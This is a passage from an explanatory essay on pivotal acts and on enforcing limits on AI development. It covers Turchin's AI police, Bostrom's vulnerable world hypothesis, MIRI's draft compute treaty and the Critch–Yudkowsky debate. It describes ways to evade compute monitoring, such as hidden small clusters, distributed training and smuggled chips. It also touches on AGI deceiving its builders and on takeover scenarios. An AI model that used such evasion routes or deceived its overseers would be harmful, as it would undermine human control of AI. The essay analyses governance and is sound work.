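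That admission weakens the whole plan, because the police must cover the strongest rival's laboratories as thoroughly as everyone else's. A single exempt country could build the dangerous AI. A major advantage might win concessions from that rival, but complete access to its most secret research would be a very large one. The state would also have perhaps a year to discover its lead, use it and build the surveillance system. Some kinds of lead would not help it build that system. Turchin noted that a program that excelled at nuclear strategy could not be turned into a police force, so its owners would have to invent something else quickly.

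### What the police would watch for

The AI police would begin by identifying every person and institution able to build a dangerous AI. Turchin wanted monitoring instruments inside every research centre that could build one. The system would combine data from these instruments with the kinds of information that intelligence agencies already collect. He saw China's use of face recognition as a partial forerunner.

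The AI police would then look for warning signs. Turchin's example was software from the American company Palantir that searches large databases about people for hidden connections. Police in New Orleans used it to analyse people's activity on social networks and pick out potential criminals, whom they then watched more closely. The AI police would apply the same method to people who might be doing forbidden AI research, and stop them before they succeeded. Turchin did not specify who would decide when to intervene, or what would happen to someone the system wrongly identified.

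Those details matter because few of the people able to build dangerous AI would try to. Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill and ten of them are secretly trying. A system that catches 99% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent would flag about ten guilty people and 1,000 innocent ones. Even if it has an independent 99% chance of catching each of the ten, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one escapes, because the chance of catching all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

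A thousand false alarms would be tolerable if each led to a short inspection, but not if each led to an arrest. Misses are harder to accept, because one undetected project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. These accuracy figures are also optimistic. Ordinary predictive policing can learn from a long record of crimes, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence in secret, so the AI police would have no past cases to learn from. Monitoring the large computing facilities that advanced AI needs might avoid some of this guesswork about people.

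Turchin was most concerned that an AI police force might watch everyone except its own operators, who are well placed to build the forbidden AI themselves. He suggested that a decentralised system, in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing, might avoid this problem, but he did not work out how it would run.

### Who would control it?

The people who control the system could abuse it in many other ways. Goertzel considered whether the Nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He replied partly that they would be afraid to, since others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is not reassuring, and the same suspicion might tempt rivals to seize the developers even if no password existed. His better suggestion was to build the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, which would make a hidden override harder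 to insert.

Turchin's proposal to use narrow software instead of a superintelligence reduces the risk that the system will pursue its own goals, but it also removes one safeguard against misuse by the people who run it. Goertzel's Nanny, if it worked, would refuse an order that most of humanity opposed. Narrow police software has no goal that would lead it to refuse, so a face-recognition program will find whichever faces its owners ask for, whether they belong to rogue scientists or opposition politicians.

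Turchin did not expect those people to be especially good. He thought a state taking over the world would more likely act from nationalist or sectarian motives than from a wish to prevent superintelligence. It might overestimate its lead and start a world war. If it won, it might become a permanent totalitarian government, or provoke its opponents into catastrophic terrorism.

Corruption could also weaken the state. Turchin described a "mafia state", whose officials take risks for private profit and leave society to bear the losses. Such officials care mainly about staying in power and making money soon, so they make poor guardians against a danger that may be years away. They might even sell exemptions to the projects they were supposed to stop. The regime might also fail to foresee new dangers if it used only simple AI, but adopting more advanced AI would bring back the control problem.

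Turchin still concluded that his approach might be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. This conclusion depends on his assumptions that nobody can build a safe superintelligence and that states will not cooperate in time. A reader who thinks either safe superintelligence or timely cooperation has a reasonable chance would need to weigh that option against Turchin's plan, which could fail through war or tyranny even if all the software worked.

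### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thought humanity had avoided drawing one so far by luck. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, people's motives vary widely, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems.

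The threat of punishment would not be enough, because some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom therefore considered policing that could intervene before they acted. His most vivid example was a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell described it as a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, which would send its recordings to "freedom centers" where AI would monitor them. A press account posted to the Extropy mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* put the cost at $140 a tag and the total at less than 1% of the world's annual output. At $140 each, tags for nearly eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion.

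Many readers took the tag for a policy proposal. Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general ability to survive black balls would require. His critics have disputed how much this qualification changes. After a reader objected to the criticism in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author admitted that some of the wording was loose and agreed that Bostrom was arguing "pro tanto", meaning that protection from black balls counts in favour of surveillance but other considerations might outweigh it. The reader added that Bostrom would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism carry enormous risks.

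Another critique, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argued that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That matters less for AI than for a weapon. Yudkowsky and Turchin both think a company could destroy humanity with an AI that it sincerely expected to be useful, so the police would have to stop well-meaning people too. Unlike a weapon that anyone could make at home, the most advanced AI systems take large organisations and a great deal of equipment to build. As long as that remains true, policing AI does not require everyone to wear a camera.

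In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković worried that surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later makes contact with aliens, she invites them to invade. Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation, and that governments should therefore be careful not to expand it, even with good intentions.

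A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. Turchin had also expected a global police state to provoke terrorism. Ćirković offered his idea as an addition to Bostrom's policies rather than a refutation, and it probably could not replace them. Bostrom thought halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the danger from technologies that individuals can use by only 5% or 10%, because in many cases a very small number of people would be enough.

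Ćirković also wanted researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could avoid developing catastrophic ones instead of having to monitor everyone afterward. For AI, such a map would need to separate useful narrow systems from dangerous general ones. Turchin's proposal depends on the same boundary, which has become harder to find.

### Does the line between narrow and general AI still hold?

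When Turchin wrote, AGI was lagging behind narrow AI, and he expected this gap to give a state its short opportunity. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that the dramatic advances of the past several years had instead been in general-purpose AI. Companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it, he wrote, and new systems were beginning to match or exceed people in many kinds of thinking.

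This makes Turchin's first stage less likely to happen as he imagined. An intelligence agency can still have the best data, but a lead in narrow tools matters less if its rivals can buy or build general ones. Turchin and colleagues also considered a state that seizes the work of a large private company. That now looks like a more plausible way to gain a lead, but the state would then have a general system.

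A general-purpose model could also serve as the police. The models of 2026 can read messages in many languages, examine program code and summarise a laboratory's records, whereas a narrow program that looks for known patterns might miss a new method or a well-disguised project. However, a model that understands AI research well enough to recognise a forbidden experiment may also understand it well enough to help carry one out. Turchin borrowed from another writer, Alex Mennen, the condition that a safe but dominant AI should be better at taking over the world than at programming AIs. Models that are good at writing software fit this condition badly.

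Restricting the police to narrow components might not solve the problem either. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described how flexible general intelligence could emerge from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new services. Turchin and colleagues thought that such a collection could provide the surveillance needed to stop a rogue AI. They also cited the writer Gwern's argument that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient. A collection of narrow AIs could therefore become general even if none of its parts were.

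An AI that polices AI development would not necessarily have to be superintelligent. If it acts early enough, its opponents are people who have not yet finished building the dangerous system. Goertzel thought that his AI Nanny would catch such people as easily as an adult supervises a room full of chimpanzees. A human-level AI would not have this advantage, and a hidden project could use AI of similar ability to disguise its work. The policing AI would have to rely on better access, through inspections and instruments that the people under investigation could not easily deceive.

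Builders could also limit the system's authority instead of its abilities. A general model might have access only to the records of a few research centres and report suspicious activity to human inspectors, who would decide what to do. It could do far less harm by mistake than an AI that controlled robots and factories. But as soon as someone changed its permissions, it could start searching private messages for dissidents, which a narrow system such as a Go program cannot do.

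## What would enforcement have to stop, and for how long could it hold?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building with a very large power supply, and people with rare skills. These are easier to detect than an intention to build something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI progress to computing power, better algorithms and data. An enforcement system could try to restrict any of these.

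MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; latest version in conference proceedings, July 2026). A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe the plan would work technically if states adopted it now, but they accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that governments do not yet have the political will.

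The draft limits the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and would be monitored. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, although the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

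These limits are well below the amount of computing companies already use to train models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model either, so the team set the limits low.

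### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Chip factories are the easiest place to start enforcement. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition could limit total production.

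A country outside the agreement might try to build its own supply chain. That would be hard to hide, although China already has the beginnings of one. Taiwan's uncertain legal status is another difficulty, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

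Watching factories doesn't control the chips that companies have already sold. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments could require owners to report their chips, check the reports against sales records, and pay people to hand chips over. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and the team estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

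Large data centres can be identified by their electricity use. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Someone could hide the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, but inspectors could visit the smelters.

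How hard a cluster is to find depends on its size. Intelligence services can easily find a centre with 100,000 H100s, and can probably find one with 10,000. The team is unsure about 1,000 and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. By its figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and therefore 10^25 in about four months, so clusters of this size are a serious gap in the plan. A cluster of sixteen is harder to find but would take two years to reach even 10^24.

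### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how the owners use them. The draft allows people to keep running existing models (inference). Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could connect the chips with cables too slow for training. They could also measure power use, install cameras, and rerun a job the owner had declared to see whether they got the same result. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn it off.

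A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would first give the coalition's technical staff access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

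A developer could try to evade these checks by spreading a large training run over many small clusters. The draft therefore treats separate machines as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them, and it restricts research into training methods that would work without such a connection. A determined state could probably defeat the security features of current chips, which makes them unreliable for remote monitoring. The team thinks good replacements would take two to five years to develop, so people would have to do much of the checking in person at first.

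### Research and released models

The limits on computing power would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on narrow applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

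A government could begin by stopping the funding and publication of restricted work, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. It could also interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people essential to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. Whistleblowers could report secret projects and receive asylum abroad.

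These measures would work best against large projects. A few people developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice, and millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft also leaves open the possibility of restricting other fields that might lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections in a nervous system. Restricting connectomics could obstruct uploading, which would probably depend on it.

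Published research is easy to detect but impossible to take back. The same is true of a model's released weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Authorities could remove copies from public websites, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The draft doesn't try to stop that use, but it sets a separate limit on further training to prevent people from making the models much more capable. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach that limit, so people with unregistered chips could still make smaller modifications.

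### When someone breaks the rules

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. The draft's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

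As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb its data centre. The attacking country would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. The council would then review whether the attack was justified. These rules would apply to projects in countries outside the agreement too.

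The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China, the two countries best able to run a secret project, could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each check the other with its own intelligence services. Either could also use force without the council's permission, but attacking the other would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the threat of force is much more credible against a small country.

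A member could also leave after a year's notice if it first gave up its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing could happen here. As one remedy, they mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use the switches for another purpose.

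### Which parts would need new AI?

Most of this work would not require new AI. Governments already have satellites, inspectors and sales records, and the IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Existing software could help analysts compare satellite images with electricity records. Getting governments to give inspectors access is the larger obstacle.

Some enforcement tasks would be hard for people to do at the necessary scale. An inspector may be able to tell that a data centre is running an existing model, but not whether someone is using it to design a better one. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, although it is unclear how many they miss. Checking every data centre for forbidden AI research would probably require a capable AI, because there would be a vast amount of text and code to examine.

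Research that needs few chips is even harder to police, because counting chips does not reveal it. An AI could search people's messages for signs of it, but that would again mean worldwide surveillance of individuals. Some supporters of pivotal acts have suggested that task AIs could instead strengthen an ordinary ban by improving cybersecurity and chip controls. A government could then start with existing tools and add AI where those tools proved inadequate.

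### How better methods wear down a limit

A fixed limit on computing becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^25 FLOP today, and researchers cut that requirement to a third of its previous level each year. After five years, training would take 10^25 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If they cut it to a sixth each year instead, training would take 10^25 / 6^5, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

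The rate of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at the research institute Epoch AI. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and excluded improvements made after initial training. Scher and colleagues use this figure, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The faster rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's ability is k log F + b, where F is the computing used to train it, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that developers had trained in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability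 fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

That estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k with three families of models, which gave central results of 4, 5 and 20 times a year and a full range of 1 to 50. The model also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computing at every scale, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported a much higher rate. It found that the computing needed to match an earlier model's test scores fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on the averaging method. Its author forecast a 20-fold drop for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. At the forecast rate, a system that needed 10^25 FLOP would fall below the draft's ban threshold within a year.

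In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that the method gave very different answers for different levels of ability. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them for the tests. But the critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted that the computing needed to match one recent model would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year.

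The researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Copying an existing model's abilities is easier than reaching them for the first time, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The rate of catching up therefore matters most if somebody has already built the dangerous system. If nobody has, there is no such model to copy, and the slower rates may be a better guide.

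The table below shows how long the draft's limits would last if nobody changed them. The rate of 1.5 times illustrates what might happen if restrictions slowed research, and is not a measurement.

| Yearly improvement | Computing needed after five years | Time until it falls below 10^24 FLOP | Time until it falls below 10^22 FLOP | Training time on sixteen H100s after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
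| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 years | 17 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 30 days |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | less than a day |

Today, the same sixteen chips would need about twenty years. The coalition could respond by lowering its limits, but to give the same protection after five years of progress at 3 times a year, the limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one H100. That limit would cover ordinary home computers, since MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. The team doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

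### Would a ban slow the improvements?

All of these rates come from a period when companies spent heavily on research and could publish or use whatever they discovered. An effective ban would remove much of that effort. It would also prevent large experiments, and some methods only show their value at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which improved efficiency by 10 to 50 times at large scale. Researchers limited to small experiments might overlook the next such method.

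Better data might be harder to stop. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, improvements in data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The draft would let developers in the monitored range use only approved ways of preparing data. But someone could collect and clean good training data without many chips, and the work might not look like AI research.

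Progress could also come in jumps. Ho's 2024 study estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at a threefold gain per year. A secret discovery of that size could undermine the limits before the coalition knew about it. Existing models could also speed up the search for such discoveries if people were able to use them for research.

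A system that needs 10^25 FLOP today would stay above the 10^22 line for thirty years only if the coalition held efficiency improvements to about 26% a year (1.26^30 is roughly 1,000). Nobody knows whether a research ban could slow them that much. Without a ban, the limits in the draft would probably last a few years, far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues want to prepare for.

### What if enforcement starts late?

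Governments probably won't adopt the whole draft at once. MIRI imagines the United States and China starting with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and some tracking of chips. They would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. This gradual approach may be politically realistic, but training methods would keep improving and companies would keep releasing models throughout the negotiations.

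By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The downloadable models included R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. A ban would come too late to stop people from obtaining models trained with this much compute.

The best models that anyone can download usually trail the best private ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Since Chinese companies have released many of the strongest downloadable models, this is a rough, indirect estimate of the gap, which may have changed since. If it is still about six months, governments would have roughly that long after the first dangerous private model to prevent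 a downloadable equivalent, assuming nobody stole the original.

Once people could download a dangerous model, limiting new training would not be enough. Authorities would also have to control who ran the model, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Their plan depends heavily on that judgement, which is now more than a year old. If it no longer holds, the coalition would have to monitor ordinary use of AI from the beginning, which is the task inspectors are least able to do.

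### Pressure inside the winning project

Even if enforcement stopped every outside competitor, it might gain little time. The people in charge would eventually have to decide what a superintelligence should do, and they could come under pressure to decide quickly. Rival factions might each fear that another would push its plan through first. Others might not want to wait while people died of diseases that a superintelligence could cure.

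One writer illustrates this with a case in which nearly everything goes well. With permission from the UN Security Council, someone launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects and ensures that the next AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. The designers have little time to choose, and nobody has noticed a flaw in one of the proposed goals. That goal combines everyone's preferences in a way that seems fair, but an AI that followed it would make people content while gradually persuading them not to live very long. Humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone objecting.

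As a safeguard, the designers add an idealised judge who can veto the result. But the judge turns out to be anxious and reluctant to object to a future in which everybody seems happy. Removing the competitors has not given the designers enough time to find the mistake.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act does not require the act to gain ample time, although one reader replied that it must. In this example, the first AI prevents a nearly certain catastrophe, so it is clearly worth having even if the designers later make a bad choice. The writer's main conclusion is that people should start studying now which goals would be safe, because they may not have time after the competitors are gone. That seems sensible however likely the pressure is.

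Supporters of a long ban also point out that nothing physical forces it to end, because chips come from factories, and whoever controls the factories can keep controlling them. Task AIs could remove one reason to hurry by speeding up medical research. Others worry that nobody would ever feel ready to lift the ban. Supporters answer that people could learn from a series of gradually more capable task AIs, and would have plenty of time to try this before concluding that it had failed.

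MIRI's draft would require both the United States and China to agree before the coalition could loosen its rules, so an impatient faction in one country could not do it alone. However, Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might fear a secret project enough to consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. As training became cheaper, it would be harder to assure them that no such project existed.

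## Must one actor do it, and does planning to do it raise the danger?

Andrew Critch thinks planning a pivotal act can cause the same kind of panic as a suspected secret project. In two essays in 2022, he argued that a laboratory makes the world more dangerous by intending to shut down its rivals, even if it never gets the chance.

Critch was writing about a plan in which a laboratory builds safe AGI and uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force. His examples of force included hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get the competitors closed by law. He also counted demonstrating such powers and ordering competitors to stop. Critch had heard dozens of people argue for something like this. Some joked about it, but when he pressed them, at least a dozen turned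 out to be serious.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate its hostility toward the rest of the world. Critch expected them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. Staff also change jobs, so the plan would be hard to keep secret. Once other companies learned that the laboratory was willing to destroy their property, they might fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They would then have a reason to finish first and to take more risks to do so.

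The laboratory would also have internal problems. As it grew, colleagues would know each other less well, and a new employee who voiced ordinary doubts might look like a traitor. Its chief executive would have to worry that someone willing to break into other companies for the greater good might have a different idea of the greater good and leave with the laboratory's AI on a memory stick. If the laboratory did gain a decisive advantage, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, which could lead to rash decisions.

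Critch gave no examples of this happening, and could hardly have done so, because he thought none of the leading companies had such a plan. His predictions are plausible, but companies already race each other for money and prestige, and would do so even if they didn't fear sabotage. The important question is how much worse the plan would make the race.

Others were worried because the companies had no such plan. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that a company that aligns its own AGI but does nothing about everyone else's has created a lot of value without reducing the risk of extinction, because somebody else can still build an unaligned AGI. On this view, global regulation of hardware and data has to take the place of the pivotal act.

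### Where Critch thinks the argument goes wrong

Supporters of the plan start from two claims that Critch accepts. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. Supporters conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

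Critch first objected to the words "the group lets". He would say "the world lets", because the two claims imply only that somebody has to stop the other projects. He is right about the logic, because the supporters' conclusion follows only if nobody else will stop those projects in time.

He also saw no reason for a company to wait until it has AGI and then use the AGI directly. Well before then, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Force is therefore not the only option, but whether this alternative is a good one depends on how early the demonstrations come and how quickly the outsiders respond.

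Some of the people Critch met said openly that laboratories must use force because otherwise nothing would get done. This is the missing claim, and it is a prediction about governments rather than a fallacy, so it could be right or wrong.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggested non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics with less harm to people than a bomb. His last objection is to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build these devices, because if an AGI recommends attacking other people's property, its builders may be unable to tell whether it is deceiving them. It seems reasonable to want somebody to be ready to destroy a runaway system without wanting a company to decide when,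 even if you aren't optimistic about governments.

### A pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch kept the goal of a large change in humanity's course but dropped the idea that one person, institution or AI should cause it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

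Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that nothing weak enough to be harmless could do the whole job of preventing catastrophic AI, but he took this as a reason for no single actor to try. He argued that a process involving many actors would be safer because it can happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier in some ways, because the people involved would not constantly alarm everyone else or have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He admitted that such a process involves many coordination problems, and he did not claim that humanity would solve them.

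Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to a country that refused, and whether they would use drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He said nobody could judge whether Critch had a gentler plan until Critch described one in detail.

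Other readers then tried to fill in the details, and mostly ended up supporting Yudkowsky's point. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still needed an explosive warhead, so a network of emitters would be a network of missiles that launched automatically whenever software reported a rogue AI. A false alarm would then trigger a missile strike, for example from the United States on a suspected AI in China.

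The same reader was more hopeful about security. Engineers can already make some systems very hard to hack without help from a superhuman AI. For example, a satellite can run fixed code that nobody can modify on three separate computers that compare their results. But another reader doubted that this would work for the detector. It would have to process large amounts of unpredictable data to recognise a rogue AI, using complicated, regularly updated software that an AI could attack.

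So the example is poor, and Yudkowsky was right to ask for the details, but he did not show that the number of parties makes no difference. If inspectors close an illegal data centre under a treaty that its government signed, they are using force, but the owner knew the rule beforehand and no foreign government has to wonder whether it will be next. MIRI's draft agreement, which allows members to bomb a data centre as a last resort, is about as explicit about force as Yudkowsky could ask, and many institutions would carry it out.

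### Would governments act in time?

The AI researcher John Wentworth challenged Critch's hope that demonstrations would bring in outside help. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe in ways that can make it more dangerous. The world had not banned it, despite many proposed rules and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. Wentworth asked how demonstrations of AI would lead governments to a joint ban when those of gain-of-function research had not.

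He called the analogy imperfect, but thought that AI would be harder to ban. People know what a plague looks like and why it is dangerous, whereas the worst problems with an AI may be difficult to notice. Also, no one stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research, as some people do from AI.

Several replies cited other historical cases. In 1945, nobody could have laid out how governments would avoid destroying each other with nuclear weapons, but so far they have avoided it. The arms control agreements of 1972 covered nuclear and biological weapons. The treaty talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds the Montreal Protocol, which banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The speaker used such cases to show that regulating a technology worldwide is not a crazy idea, but warned against concluding that it would be easy.

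Another reader thought that a shock such as COVID-19 changes officials' priorities, even though it doesn't make them any cleverer. Someone who had already met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the trials before the pandemic would have got approval much faster. This may be the best answer to Wentworth, whose example shows that frightening evidence is not enough by itself, but doesn't show what happens if a detailed plan is ready when the evidence arrives. One commenter had heard people suggest campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice, because a failed attempt at that would do less damage than a failed attempt to regulate AI.

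Wentworth's second argument does not depend on governments being hopeless. He granted that planning a unilateral act would cause trouble, but argued that what matters is whether it lowers the risk of extinction more than working towards a joint act. He thought it made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the effects of the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth said he had counted them, but neither showed a calculation.

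Whether a plan to end the danger is worth having may depend on how many laboratories adopt one. Suppose one laboratory's plan has a 2% chance of ending the danger but frightens rivals into cutting corners, which raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That plan is worth having. But an argument that persuades one careful laboratory will probably persuade several. If five adopt such plans, and the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to align the AI, their combined chance of success is still not far above 2%, but each plan frightens the other laboratories. Together the plans could raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points.

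Another commenter asked what the team would do the day after it melted the world's GPUs. The commenter expected every government to regard the team as an enemy. Unless it could hold off all their armies, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on, angrier than before. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat every army in the world, and would probably have to become the government. To the commenter, an AI that could do all this safely did not seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

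A reply suggested that the AI might instead win governments over with propaganda, or make long-lasting nanomachines that would destroy GPUs and do little else. The commenter considered propaganda another way of taking over the world, and expected people to design chips that the nanomachines would not recognise.

One reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a person who already ruled the world could do without clever technology. Any realistic plan falls between these extremes.

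### Should people stop discussing it?

Critch's second essay also drew a long reply from a defender of pivotal acts, who welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but feared that Critch's criticism would make pivotal acts shameful to talk about. Someone who thinks humanity will probably not need a pivotal act, but sees a 10% chance that it will, should want other people to work out the details calmly in advance, since a group that first considers the idea at the last minute is more likely to get it wrong.

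The defender also pointed out that "safer" can mean either causing less harm oneself or reducing harm overall. In the early days of COVID-19, American regulators blocked many tests. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but people suffered far more from the lack of tests. A laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act likewise reduces the harm it might cause, but another laboratory may destroy the world in the meantime. Every extra institution involved adds delay, and careful projects are probably already slower than careless ones.

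A critic answered that the chance of needing such an act was more like 2% to 5%. The critic also thought that the pressure on LessWrong ran the other way, and that many people there already believed in sudden turning points and dismissed ordinary political measures as naive. Both complaints may be accurate, since a proposal that sounds normal on LessWrong can alarm a government. Critch's argument concerns laboratories that intend to act, and gives much less reason to discourage outsiders from analysing the idea. An open discussion can still frighten people if the participants work at the laboratories.

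### One decisive event or many layers?

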